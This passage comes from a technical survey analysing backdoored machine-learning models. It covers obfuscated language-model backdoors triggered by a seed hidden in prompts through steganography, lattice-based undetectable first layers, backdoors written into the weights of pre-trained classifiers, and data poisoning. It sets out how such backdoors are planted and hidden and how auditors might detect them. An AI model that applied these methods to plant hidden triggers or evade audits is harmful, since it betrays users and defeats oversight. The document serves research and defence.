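Kalavasis and colleagues extend the construction to language models, which take a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output probabilities for the next one. Snoogle's circuit now contains an honest model and a malicious one, and switches to the malicious model when it finds the secret seed in the prompt.

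Text has no trailing digits to hold the seed, so the construction assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message inside another text. The function $\mathrm{Hide}(t,m)$ takes a prompt $t$ and a string of bits $m$ and outputs an altered prompt, from which a second function recovers $m$:

$$\mathrm{Recover}(\mathrm{Hide}(t,m))=m.$$

As an illustration, Kalavasis and colleagues suggest encoding bits as typos, with a correctly spelled word standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A 128-bit seed would then need at least 128 suitable words, about 64 of them misspelled. A reader would notice so many typos, so a practical scheme would have to hide the bits much better.

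For language models, neither the formal definition nor the theorem limits how much the prompt may change, whereas the theorem for classifiers bounds the distance between the original and altered inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues say informally that the hidden signal should leave the apparent meaning of the text intact, but the formal definition allows $\mathrm{Hide}$ to discard the prompt and output an unrelated text that encodes the seed. A useful definition would need some measure of similarity in meaning, or a requirement that altered prompts be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones.

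The theorem also covers only the next token. To generate a longer answer, the model adds each new token to its input, and $\mathrm{Recover}$ must still find the seed in the extended text. The definition does not guarantee that it can, although a decoder that reads only the start of the prompt would work until that text no longer fits in the model's input window.

This version is white-box undetectable, but it is replicable because it has no signature check. Anyone who sees one altered prompt and knows the encoding can recover the seed and hide it in other prompts. Because iO requires circuits of equal size, the honest language model needs enough padding to make room for a second model.

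### An artificial baseline

Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models in this construction are contrived because they must contain obfuscated circuits. They add that the constructions are inefficient and "remain far from practical", even though cryptographers believe that iO exists under well-founded assumptions. The construction therefore satisfies the 2022 definition, which allows any Train, but does not settle the 2022 question about natural training procedures.

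Kalavasis and colleagues defend the baseline by noting that companies have honest reasons to obfuscate, since weights can reveal trade secrets and training data. Software companies already distribute compiled programs without the source code. A company with a good obfuscator could similarly let customers run its model on their own hardware without revealing how it works.

These are reasons to want ideal obfuscation, where the code reveals no more than queries would. The theorem uses iO, which guarantees only that equivalent circuits look alike after obfuscation. It is also unclear why an honest company would pad its circuit as much as a backdoor requires. The defence would be stronger if the result held for methods that companies use. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether heuristic obfuscation could make the attack practical and whether a cryptographic tool weaker than iO would be enough.

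### Refusing obfuscated models

An auditor who can refuse obfuscated models does not need to detect this backdoor. Networks from the pipeline are easy to recognise by their layers for extracting binary digits and their many copies of one circuit. If the baseline is ordinary training, a test for these features is an efficient distinguisher with an advantage close to one. The test gives no evidence of a backdoor, however, because it would also flag every model that an honest company obfuscates this way.

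If Snoogle responds by delivering the network without obfuscation, the auditor can find the verifier by reading it. She still cannot conclude that the models she accepts are clean, because the random-feature backdoor needs no obfuscation and would pass her rule against obfuscated networks. The rule is also hard to state in general, because the weights of an ordinary trained network are difficult to interpret too. Specifying which architectures and training procedures are acceptable would be safer than banning networks that look obfuscated.

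A company with real secrets to protect could instead show a trusted examiner the original network and the random numbers it used for obfuscation. The examiner would repeat the conversion and compare the result with the delivered file. Snoogle could not pass this check by submitting a clean original, because obfuscation never changes what a circuit computes, so no choice of random numbers would turn the clean circuit into the backdoored one. It would have to submit a network that already contained the backdoor, and the examiner could then audit that network in its unobfuscated form.

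## Statistically undetectable backdoors in deep networks

The obfuscated backdoor is undetectable only if the bank accepts obfuscated networks from every supplier. Bogdanov and colleagues need a smaller concession, which is that the network's first layer must be a random matrix that stays fixed during training. Snoogle can add many later layers and train them by almost any method. Even a distinguisher with unlimited computing power can hardly detect the backdoor, and under standard assumptions nobody without the key can match the key holder. However, the key does something different from the earlier ones, and the backdoor does not meet the 2022 standard of undetectability.

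### Changing the input without changing the output

In the earlier constructions, a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. Here the key is a vector $z$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, and adding it to any input leaves the output almost unchanged, whereas adding a random vector of the same kind would change the output a great deal. Two different inputs with unusually close outputs form an invariance-based adversarial example.

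Such a key is of little use against a loan classifier. An applicant who adds $z$ to a denied application gets another denial, and any two approved applications already have the same output. The key is more useful when the network outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input, because similar inputs are supposed to get similar lists. Suppose the bank uses Snoogle's embeddings to check scanned documents against the originals on file. The key holder could submit a scan so covered in noise that no clerk could read it, and its embedding would still match the original's.

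Adding the key $z$ alone changes each pixel by one grey level out of 256, which nobody would notice, so it is unsurprising that the two images have similar embeddings. To make a visible change, the key holder adds a multiple such as $50z$, which moves the first layer's output 50 times as far as $z$ does. If $z$ moves the output by a billionth, $50z$ moves it by only 50 billionths.

### The three constraints

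The network has the form $F(x)=g(Ax)$. The matrix $A$ is the first layer, which maps $n$ input numbers to $m$ numbers, and $g$ represents all the later layers.

The first constraint is that $A$ stays frozen, has independent standard Gaussian entries, and compresses the input ($m \ll n$). By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such random matrices roughly preserve the distances between data points, and engineers use them to shrink data before further processing.

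The second constraint is that $g$ is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for some positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$\alpha\|u-v\|\le\|g(u)-g(v)\|\le\beta\|u-v\|.$$

The upper bound keeps the later layers from magnifying the tiny difference that $z$ leaves after the first layer. The lower bound keeps them from creating new collisions, which an attacker could find without using $A$. A classifier fails the lower bound because its last layers reduce many numbers to one score, or to ten, so some different inputs produce the same output. The key still works on a classifier, but the proof that nobody without the key can do the same no longer applies.

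The third constraint is that inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range. Without it, anyone could find a non-zero solution to $Ax=0$ by elimination, since $m$ equations in more than $m$ unknowns always have one. Rounding that solution to small whole numbers usually gives a vector that no longer satisfies the equations. Bogdanov and colleagues justify this constraint by noting that computers store all data to finite precision.

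### Choosing the vector before the matrix

With a single row, finding $z$ means choosing signs that make a sum cancel. For the row $(1.31, -0.42, 0.77, 0.25, -1.08, 0.63)$, reversing the sign of the third entry gives a sum of $-0.08$. None of the 64 sign patterns gives a sum closer to zero, and only the same pattern with every sign reversed ties it. A row of 100 entries has $2^{100}$ patterns, and the best of them typically comes within about $10^{-29}$ of zero, far closer than any known efficient method gets.

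With $m$ rows, one vector has to make all $m$ sums small at once. Vectors that bring every sum within about $\sqrt n\,2^{-n/m}$ of zero usually exist, but the best efficient method known for vectors of $\pm1$s reaches only about $\sqrt m$. At $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, these bounds are about $10^{-28}$ and 10. If worst-case lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can find a non-zero vector of moderately sized integers that brings every sum within $m^{-\varepsilon}$ of zero, for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. This hardness result comes partly from *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025), which the same three researchers wrote with Vinod Vaikuntanathan.

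Snoogle avoids the search by choosing $z$ first. It draws $z$ at random and picks a tiny target $b_i$ for each row, from a Gaussian restricted to values within $\kappa\sqrt n$ of zero. It then draws the row $a_i$ from the Gaussian distribution conditioned on $\langle a_i,z\rangle=b_i$. Equivalently, it draws an ordinary Gaussian vector $r_i$ and shifts it along $z$:

$$a_i=r_i+\frac{b_i-\langle r_i,z\rangle}{n}\,z.$$

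With 10,000 inputs, $\langle r_i,z\rangle$ typically has a magnitude of about 100, so the shift changes each entry by about 0.01, compared with the entries' standard deviation of 1. Everything after this step, including the training data and the weight updates, is the same as in honest training.

### Definition 6 and backdoor strength

In Definition 6, Bogdanov and colleagues keep the three algorithms of the 2022 definition but rename Train and Backdoor "ModelGen" and "BackdoorGen". The definition has three requirements.

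- Statistical undetectability: the total variation distance between the full descriptions of the honest model $F$ and the backdoored model $\hat F$ tends to zero. Total variation distance is the largest advantage that any distinguisher can have, however long it runs.
- Collision generation: for every input $x$, Activate outputs a different input $x'$ with $\|\hat F(x')-\hat F(x)\|\le\delta_0$. The largest entry of $x'$ may exceed that of $x$ by at most 1.
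- Collision resistance: an efficient attacker who has all the weights but not the key has only a negligible chance of finding any two different inputs, with entries between $-B$ and $B$, whose outputs are within $\delta_1$ of each other.

The backdoor strength is $\delta_1/\delta_0$. If the key holder can bring two outputs within 0.001 of each other and no efficient attacker can get below 0.1, the strength is 100. The comparison favours the attacker because it needs only one colliding pair of its own choosing, while the key has to work on every input.

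Their main result, Theorem 7, covers networks of depth $d$ whose hidden units are leaky ReLUs, which leave positive numbers alone and multiply negative ones by a small slope $s$. Each later weight matrix may stretch some directions more than others, but by a factor of at most $\gamma$. If $m$ grows at least as fast as some power of $n$ but more slowly than $n$, then under the lattice assumption there is a statistically undetectable backdoor of strength

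$$\frac{\delta_1}{\delta_0}=\Omega\!\left(\frac{s^{d}\;2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\;m^{1/2+\varepsilon}\;\gamma^{\,d-1}}\right).$$

With $n=10{,}000$, $m=100$, the common slope of 0.01 and $\gamma=1$, the formula gives about 13 million for ten layers, ignoring constants and $\varepsilon$. For fifteen layers it gives about 0.001, which is too small to guarantee anything. The value falls because the proof assumes the worst case, in which every layer shrinks the distance between the attacker's two outputs by a factor of 100. The network depth that the theorem covers therefore depends on how strongly the first layer compresses.

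The key holder's half of the proof is short. Adding $z$ moves the first layer's output by at most about $\sqrt{mn}\,2^{-n/m}$, and the later layers multiply this by at most $\beta$. (The published value of $\delta_0$ omits the factor $\sqrt n$, but the published $\delta_1$ is too small by the same factor, so the ratio is right.)

To prove the attacker's half, suppose an attacker finds two inputs with very close outputs. By the lower bound on $g$, the first layer must already have brought them close, so their difference is a non-zero whole-number vector that $A$ sends almost to zero. Finding such a vector is hard for an honest Gaussian matrix, but Snoogle's matrix is only statistically close to one. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1, an attack could in principle succeed on 1% of backdoored matrices and on no honest ones. Bogdanov and colleagues rule this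 out with a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence $D_2$. If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on backdoored matrices, it succeeds with probability at least $p^2/e^{D_2}$ on honest ones. With $D_2$ close to zero, a 1% success rate on backdoored matrices implies a rate of at least about 0.01% on honest ones, which is enough to contradict the hardness assumption.

### Attackers who do better than the key holder

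The 2022 paper has no counterpart to the third requirement, and its random-feature backdoor would not meet such a requirement. Christ and Gunn observe that attackers can outdo the holder of that backdoor's key, so its strength is below 1.

The fragility of these networks suggests an attack that Bogdanov and colleagues do not describe. A random move of half a unit should flip the answer about half the time, so an attacker who tries a few such moves would probably succeed. In the million-coordinate example, a move of that size is one fortieth the size of the 20-unit key.

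This makes the label "highly replicable", which Goldwasser and colleagues give the random-feature backdoor, less meaningful. Anyone who has the weights has little reason to copy the key, because they can do better without it. Making the non-replicability game harder by giving the attacker a particular application to change does not restore the distinction, because an attacker who has seen no backdoored inputs can win that game too. The label is still meaningful for a customer with no access to the model, who could learn the key from one example and then change anyone's decision.

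The new backdoor is just as easy to copy, since $x'-x=z$. The copy is valuable here because no efficient attacker could otherwise produce even one such collision.

### Unlimited computation, but a detectable difference

The statistical guarantee is stronger than the computational one of 2022 in one respect, because the total variation bound needs no cryptographic assumption. A fast algorithm for lattice problems could make the random-feature backdoor detectable, while the new backdoor would stay hidden. However, attackers without the key might then find collisions as good as the key holder's.

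The guarantee is weaker in that it allows a larger advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance by $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor and a term that vanishes as $m$ grows. Since $m$ is at least 1, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is at least $1/\sqrt n$, which is not negligible.

Their Theorem 4 shows that a simple test achieves an advantage of this order. The auditor squares all the entries of $A$ and adds them up. For an honest matrix, the total averages $mn$. In a backdoored matrix, each row has almost no component along $z$. This lowers the row's expected sum of squares by about 1, so the total averages about $mn-m$. The auditor flags the model if the total is at most $mn-m/2$.

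At $n=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, the averages are 1,000,000 and 999,900, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. The test flags about 51.4% of backdoored models and 48.6% of honest ones, so its advantage is about 0.03. A bank with one model would learn almost nothing from this test, but that advantage is enough to show that the backdoor is not white-box undetectable in the 2022 sense.

An auditor with many models can do much better. Suppose a regulator collects $k$ models from Snoogle, each with its own independent first layer and key, and adds up all their totals. The gap between the honest and backdoored averages is now $km$, while the standard deviation is only $\sqrt{2kmn}$. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is

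$$\frac{km}{\sqrt{2kmn}}=\sqrt{\frac{km}{2n}}.$$

The gap is on the order of one standard deviation when $k$ is about $n/m$, or 100 models in the example. At $k=32n/m$, or 3,200 models, the gap is four standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between the averages errs about 2.3% of the time in each direction. No other test could succeed with far fewer than $n/m$ models, because the divergence between the two distributions grows only in proportion to $k$. If a backdoor meets the 2022 definition, an efficient auditor could not detect it from any polynomial number of models.

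Snoogle also cannot save effort by using one key $z$ for many different first layers. Suppose the regulator stacks the first-layer matrices of, again, about $n/m$ models, which gives about $n$ rows in total. An honest stack of that size maps no direction nearly as close to zero as the backdoored stack maps $z$, and standard linear algebra would find $z$ itself.

| | Random features (2022) | Compressing first layer (2026) |
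|---|---|---|
| Distinguishers covered | Efficient ones | All |
| Advantage on one model | Negligible | About $\sqrt{m/n}$ |
| Assumption needed to hide the backdoor | Lattice problems are hard | None |
| Models needed to detect it, with fresh keys | More than any polynomial number | About $n/m$ |
| Can others match the key holder? | Yes, and do better | No, if lattice problems are hard |
| Does one example reveal the key? | Yes | Yes |

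### Planted or merely present

Let $N(A)$ be the number of vectors of $\pm1$s that $A$ sends as close to zero as the key. Snoogle picks a vector first and then a matrix that sends it that close to zero, so a matrix with twice as many such vectors is twice as likely to be picked. The probability density of a backdoored matrix $A$ is therefore the honest density multiplied by $N(A)/\mathbb{E}[N]$, where the average is over honest matrices.

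The best possible test, for an auditor with unlimited time, is thus to count the vectors and flag the model if the count is above average. The undetectability proof works by showing that the count hardly varies:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2}\le 1+O\!\left(\frac mn\log\frac nm+e^{-\Omega(m)}\right).$$

The remaining variation comes mainly from pairs of nearly perpendicular vectors. Each pair contributes very little, but there are enough pairs for the total to be large.

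Honest networks therefore also contain the vectors that serve as keys. Suppose the auditor lists all of them in Snoogle's matrix and finds a thousand. Given the matrix, each is equally likely to be the one Snoogle chose, so the weights contain no trace of the choice. An honest matrix might also have a thousand. The difference is that Snoogle knows one of the keys in its matrix, and it knows this from how the matrix was generated, not from the entries.

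In the earlier constructions, an auditor with unlimited time could check whether a model has a backdoor. An honest classifier has no signature verifier, and an honest random-feature network almost certainly has no vector whose inner products with all the weights are near half-integers. With the new backdoor, almost every network of this type contains a vector that works as a key. The bank needs to know whether someone has such a vector, and the weights give almost no information about that.

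Evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as Snoogle's records or, if the auditor can get them, an input and its backdoored version. She can subtract one input from the other, multiply the difference by $A$ and see that the result is almost zero. The existence of such a vector proves little about the matrix, since honest matrices have them too. But having one is strong evidence that it was planted, because nobody is known to be able to find one after the matrix has been generated.

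### What the experiments cover

Bogdanov and colleagues built the backdoor into an embedding network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. The frozen first layer reduces the 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and an extra term in the training loss keeps the later layers from distorting distances too much. A linear classifier on the embeddings got about 89% of the test images right, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% when they made the images greyer to leave room for a visible multiple of $z$. The embeddings of an image and its backdoored version were much closer than those of two random images from the same category.

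The experiment shows that a network can meet the constraints and still learn something useful. It provides little evidence of undetectability, because at this size $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, and a bound of that order hardly limits a distinguisher's advantage. The sum-of-squares test alone has an advantage of about 0.16, and using about 100 models would reduce its error rates to 2.3%. The strength guarantee is also vacuous, because the factor $2^{n/m}$ is only 8.4, and dividing it by $\sqrt{nm}$ leaves 0.02 before any losses in the later layers. Bogdanov and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and leave the exact total variation distance to future work.

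A separate test measured strength on single matrices with 100 inputs. Three simple searches looked for vectors with entries $-1$, 0 and 1 that the matrix sends close to zero. One picks the shortest column of the matrix. The other two come from *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, one of which solves $Ax=0$ over the real numbers and rounds the solution to signs. The table compares the planted key with the best search result. Its last column separately estimates the smallest value that any vector of $\pm1$s would reach in an honest matrix.

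| Outputs $m$ | Planted $\lVert Az\rVert$ | Best search | Ratio | Smallest in an honest matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.03 | 190 million | 0.0022 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.09 | 350 million | 0.09 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.13 | 390 million | 0.36 |

Bogdanov and colleagues round these ratios up to a strength of roughly $10^9$, but the last column shows that this figure does not describe a statistically undetectable backdoor. The estimate assumes that the matrix entries have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, which fits the reported column lengths. The expected number of $\pm1$ vectors with $\|Az\|\le r$ is then about $2^nV_m(r/\sqrt{2\pi})^m$, where $V_m$ is the volume of the unit ball in $m$ dimensions. Setting this number to 1 gives the values shown.

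An honest matrix of this size essentially never maps a vector of $\pm1$s to within $10^{-9}$ of zero. A distinguisher with unlimited time could therefore search all such vectors and recognise Snoogle's matrix with near certainty. A key that stayed statistically undetectable could not do much better than the last column, so its strength against these searches would be about 14, 1 and 0.4. The formula in Theorem 7, without its constants, gives similar values of about 32, 0.7 and 0.2 for a single layer.

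Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions are no longer statistically close when the key is this good. They suggest that efficient distinguishers might still fail to tell them apart, but leave the question open. In this range, whether such a key exists again depends on the weights, so anyone who finds one has also detected the backdoor.

LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, is the obvious tool for finding the planted vector, and it must succeed if that vector stands out enough. In tests with up to 50 inputs and 10 inputs for every 3 outputs, LLL failed whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make LLL fail on larger matrices for any $\kappa$. This is weak evidence for a strength of $10^9$ at 100 inputs, since an attacker could run LLL at higher precision.

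They also ran a standard test of normality on the rows of a backdoored matrix with 30 outputs, and every p-value was above 0.1. One would expect the same result even from a detectable backdoor, because the test measures the shape of each row's distribution, not its direction.

### A key that outlasts the rest of the network

The key depends only on $A$, so it still works if the bank replaces all the later layers. If the new layers stretch distances by a factor of up to 1,000, a key with $\|Az\|=1.6\times10^{-10}$ changes the output by at most $1.6\times10^{-7}$.

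Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use the backdoor to prove ownership of the model. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can then check with only two queries that the model's outputs on $z$ and on the all-zero input are almost equal. An impostor who has all the weights has a negligible chance of producing a vector that passes this check.

The check identifies whoever generated the first layer. If another company keeps that layer and trains all the later ones from scratch, the original trainer's vector still passes the check. A company could remove the mark by replacing the first layer and retraining.

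The proof also works only once, because anyone who sees $z$ can reuse it. Bogdanov and colleagues propose using a zero-knowledge proof instead, which convinces a verifier that the trainer knows a suitable vector without revealing the vector. They expect such a proof to be reasonably fast, because it only has to show that the model gives nearly equal outputs on two inputs. A malicious trainer has no similar remedy when selling backdoored inputs, since a customer can recover $z$ by comparing a backdoored input with the original.

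## Backdoors written into pre-trained models

The bank might download a finished classifier instead of ordering one. Anyone can publish a model on a repository such as Hugging Face, so Snoogle could take a well-trained image classifier, alter some of its weights and publish the result. White-box undetectability compares the outputs of Train and Backdoor, but here Snoogle has not run Train, and it is unclear what the altered model should resemble.

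### The missing baseline

An auditor with a copy of the original file can detect any alteration by comparing the two files. The baseline for undetectability therefore has to be a distribution, and the natural candidate is the distribution of weights that honest training could have produced. Nobody has a formula for this distribution, so it is hard to prove that altered weights look like a sample from it.

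An attacker who starts from trained weights has no random component with a known distribution to replace. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem by planting their backdoor before training, in a layer that is Gaussian by design.

Choudhary and colleagues create a baseline by adding random noise to the finished model. Eggen and colleagues use the unknown distribution of trained weights as their baseline and conjecture that no practical test can distinguish altered weights from it. In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues aim instead for unelicitability, which concerns the search for inputs that trigger the backdoor and so needs no baseline of honest models.

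| Construction | Baseline | Claim | Rests on | Not proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse secret in an image classifier | The original plus noise | Undetectable (theorem) | Hardness of sparse PCA | Success rates, survival of fine-tuning |
| Direction in latent space | Honestly trained weights | Undetectable (conjecture) | No standard assumption | Undetectability, resistance to defences |
| Circuit in a transformer | None needed | Unelicitable | Security of the cryptography | That the circuit is hard to spot |

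### A sparse secret under random noise

The attack by Choudhary and colleagues alters the fully connected layers at the end of an image classifier. In such a layer, each unit has its own column of $d$ weights. If $w$ is an original column, the proof compares these two distributions:

$$\mathcal N(w,\ \tau^2 I)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal N(w,\ \tau^2 I+\sigma^2 ss^{\top}).$$

The reference model is the original model with independent noise of variance $\tau^2$ added to every weight in each altered column. The backdoored model has the same noise plus extra variance $\sigma^2$ along a secret direction $s$, a unit vector with only $k$ non-zero entries. All altered columns in a layer share the same $s$.

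Under the theorem, every efficient auditor's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, provided that sparse PCA is hard and the ratio $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$ grows more slowly than $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$, where $t$ is the number of altered columns. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the bound on the advantage cannot be negligible, because known algorithms for sparse PCA take less than exponential time.

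The theorem covers an auditor who has the original weights and must decide whether the changes to them are noise alone or noise plus a secret. In the proof, a solver adds sparse-PCA samples to the known columns, so an auditor who subtracts those columns recovers only the samples.

It does not cover an auditor who can compare the delivered model with the original by subtracting one file from the other and checking whether the result is zero. The bank can do this only if Snoogle started from a public model.

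The proof for several layers also has a gap. In each layer after the first, the secret direction uses only positions that receive their input from altered columns in the layer before. An auditor with the original model can see which columns changed, so she knows which positions the direction can use. Choudhary and colleagues argue that she cannot recover the exact direction, but she may not need it.

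Suppose each layer has 10,000 inputs and 200 altered columns, with $k=100$ and $\theta=4$, well below $k\sqrt{\log d/t}\approx 21$. The secret raises the sum of the squared changes by only 0.4 standard deviations over all positions, but by 2.8 over the 200 relevant positions. The gap does not affect the proof for a single altered layer.

The theorem is also useful only if the noisy copies are clean. Choudhary and colleagues' lemma establishes this only for inputs on which the original's top score leads by a margin. In their tests, the copies agreed with the originals on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

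The margin assumption covers only ordinary images, so noise could still change how the model classifies images with a trigger. In the experiments, the trigger's success rates on the original and the noisy copy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. Random noise seems very unlikely to create a working backdoor, so the argument's conclusion is probably correct despite this gap.

### The tested networks are outside the theorem's range

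Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures on three sets of 32-by-32 images, with ten random seeds each. The trigger changed each colour value by at most 24 out of 255. On CIFAR-10, it made the models classify 93.5% to 99.6% of images as the chosen class. The lowest rate was 60.8%, for ResNet-18 on traffic signs, where results varied widely between seeds.

The backdoored vision transformers lost at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. The noisy copies lost almost nothing, but the other two backdoored architectures lost between 5.9 and 9.1 points. An undetectable backdoor cannot cause a loss that large. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the noisy copies averaged 86.8% with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the backdoored models averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If these accuracies are roughly normally distributed, an auditor who checks for accuracy below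 85% will flag about 94% of the backdoored models and almost none of the noisy copies.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the planted signal is far stronger than the theorem allows. For ResNet-18, $d=512$, $k=22$ and $t=10$, so $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$ is about 17, while the reported values of $\theta$ start at about 9,200. Choudhary and colleagues point out that $\theta/k$ does not grow systematically with layer width, which they consider compatible with the theorem's condition. But if $\theta/k$ stayed at 419, the lowest value for ResNet-18, the width would have to exceed $e^{1{,}750{,}000}$ for $\theta$ to fall below $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$.

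With a signal this strong, an auditor who has the original model could find the secret using standard linear algebra. About 95% of the squared change in the weights would lie along a single direction, compared with about 13% for the strongest direction in pure noise. The theorem could still protect a much weaker signal, but the experiments do not show that a backdoor would work with one.

In the fine-tuning tests, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers for 20 epochs on a few hundred clean images. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 99% for two of the architectures. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, it fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

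### Directions that trained networks already have

Eggen and colleagues observe that any network that separates two classes must have a direction in its latent space (the space of values computed by its inner layers) that leads from one class to the other. Their backdoor strengthens one such direction so that a trigger can push images of a chosen source class into a target class. The backdoored network differs from the clean one only in its output layer.

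They describe detection as a hypothesis test. The auditor receives one weight matrix and must decide whether it came from the unknown distribution of clean weights or from one with extra variance along the chosen direction. They conjecture that for some settings no practical test is reliable, even if the auditor knows the direction and the signal strength.

The 2022 proof for ReLU networks does not apply because it requires Gaussian weights and a random direction. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof of the conjecture and no well-defined range of signal strengths for which it should hold.

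Even if the conjecture is true, it is weaker than white-box undetectability. Under the 2022 definition, the auditor can run Train many times and study the results. With the random-feature backdoor, she knows the honest distribution exactly and still cannot detect the backdoor. Eggen and colleagues assume instead that she has no clean model and cannot train one, so part of her difficulty is that she doesn't know what honest weights look like. Someone with enough data and computing power could find out.

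It is also unclear how much the key adds. If an auditor can estimate the direction, other attackers may be able to as well, and Eggen and colleagues do not measure how well those attackers would do. They did test their triggered images on both backdoored and clean networks. Across 16 combinations of architecture, dataset and class pair, the images reached the target class 85% to 100% of the time on the backdoored networks and 0% to 96% of the time on the clean ones.

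For one pair of blood-cell types, planting the backdoor in a vision transformer raised the rate at which triggered images fooled the network from 0% to 89%. For one pair of tissue types, the rate rose only from 96% to 100%, so the trigger was already an effective adversarial example against the clean network. In nine of the 16 cases, triggered images fooled the clean network more than half the time.

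The robustness tests covered pruning, fine-tuning, clipping large weights, adding noise and two methods that try to reconstruct the trigger. Eggen and colleagues conclude that none of these neutralised the backdoor, which seems too strong if the result is compared with the clean network. In one ResNet-18 test, clipping reduced the success rate from 88% to 35%, while the clean network's rate was 27%. Clipping had removed most of the key's advantage, even though the test limited the loss of ordinary accuracy to 5%.

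For Neural Cleanse, one of the trigger-reconstruction methods, a backdoor counted as detected only if the method identified the target class in at least five of the ten seeds. A backdoor found in four seeds would therefore count as undetected.

Eggen and colleagues suggest that the results at least approximately extend the 2022 persistence guarantees. But those guarantees require a network to have zero gradient, and these networks do not.

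### Cryptographic circuits inside a transformer

According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), Draguns and colleagues compile cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer language model. Like the signature verifier, the resulting circuit can check for a secret without containing it.

Eggen and colleagues say that no polynomially bounded attacker can elicit this backdoor, even with white-box access, but that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* makes the same distinction in a table, which lists this backdoor under "unelicitability" and the 2022 random-feature backdoor under "undetectability".

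To show that an auditor could not recognise the circuit, Draguns and colleagues would have to demonstrate that their compiled weights look like trained ones, which would require the missing baseline.

### Known detectors and all efficient detectors

Researchers often support a claim of stealth by running existing detectors. Choudhary and colleagues ran three trigger-reconstruction detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noisy copies in each of nine settings. The average advantages were 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN.

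These numbers are about what chance would produce. The advantage is an absolute difference, so errors in either direction count as positive. With samples of this size, a detector that flagged 30% of both kinds of model at random would have an average advantage of about 0.16. In eight of the nine settings, FeatureRE classified all 20 models the same way. The experiment did not include an easily detectable backdoor for comparison, so FeatureRE might have failed to detect one of those too.

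The accuracy test would have had an advantage of about 0.94 on the ResNet-18 models for CIFAR-10, but it was not among the three detectors. White-box undetectability must hold against every efficient algorithm, including simple ones that nobody thought to try, those that use full knowledge of the construction, and those invented after the model's release.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) introduces a detector that examines a language model's weights without running the model. Its top candidate was the exact trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models tested, which came from two architecture families. The detector could catch a backdoor that every older test missed. The paper does not claim that the detector works against an attacker who knows what it computes.

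Collins and colleagues tested an implementation of the random-feature backdoor, which the 2022 paper had already proved undetectable under a lattice assumption. A failed test would have suggested a programming error, parameters that were too small or, much less likely, a false assumption. For the latent-space backdoor, by contrast, the tests are the main evidence that it is hard to detect.

A proof applies only to the baseline it uses. Suppose the bank rejects any download that differs from the published original. This rule has no advantage when measured against the baseline of Choudhary and colleagues, because it rejects every backdoored model and every noisy copy. Among actual downloads, however, it catches every altered file and accepts every faithful copy. The theorem shows only that a detector that accepts the noisy copies must also miss most of the backdoored models. The bank has no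 reason to accept noisy copies if honest suppliers don't distribute them.

Choudhary and colleagues say that a detector's advantage over the noisy copies also applies to the original, because the two models classify almost all images the same way. This argument is reasonable for a detector that has access only to predictions on ordinary images, but the bank's rule compares weights.

Without the original, the bank would have to recognise the noise in the delivered weights. The theorem compares two distributions that both contain the noise, so it does not establish whether the bank could do this. Eggen and colleagues similarly object that the noisy reference is not a naturally occurring distribution of weights.

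The baseline would be realistic if honest suppliers routinely added such noise before publishing a model. This would be a much smaller burden on them than the obfuscation that Kalavasis and colleagues require, since the noise changed average accuracy by at most 0.24 percentage points in the tests. The bank could then no longer treat noise as a sign of tampering, and Snoogle could hide a sufficiently weak signal in it.

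## Backdoors trained in through poisoned data

An attacker can plant a poisoning-based backdoor by influencing a model's training examples, without editing its weights directly. Some of the examples pair a trigger with a response the attacker chose, and ordinary training teaches the model to connect the two. Researchers have built these backdoors since 2017, first in image classifiers and later in language models, and evaluate them experimentally. A 2026 theorem rules out one kind of cryptographic protection for them, though the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

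### From street signs to sleeper agents

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies a user who, like the bank, outsources training and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on held-out data. The user fixes the architecture, so an attacker cannot attach a second network that, much like the signature backdoor, recognises the trigger and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues instead used poisoned training images to build the trigger detector into the weights of the ordinary network.

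One trigger in "BadNets" was a single bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten-digit image. The paper tested all 90 ways to make a network mistake one digit for another, using a separate network for each. The error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and each network gave the attacker's chosen label to at least 99.91% of the images with the trigger.

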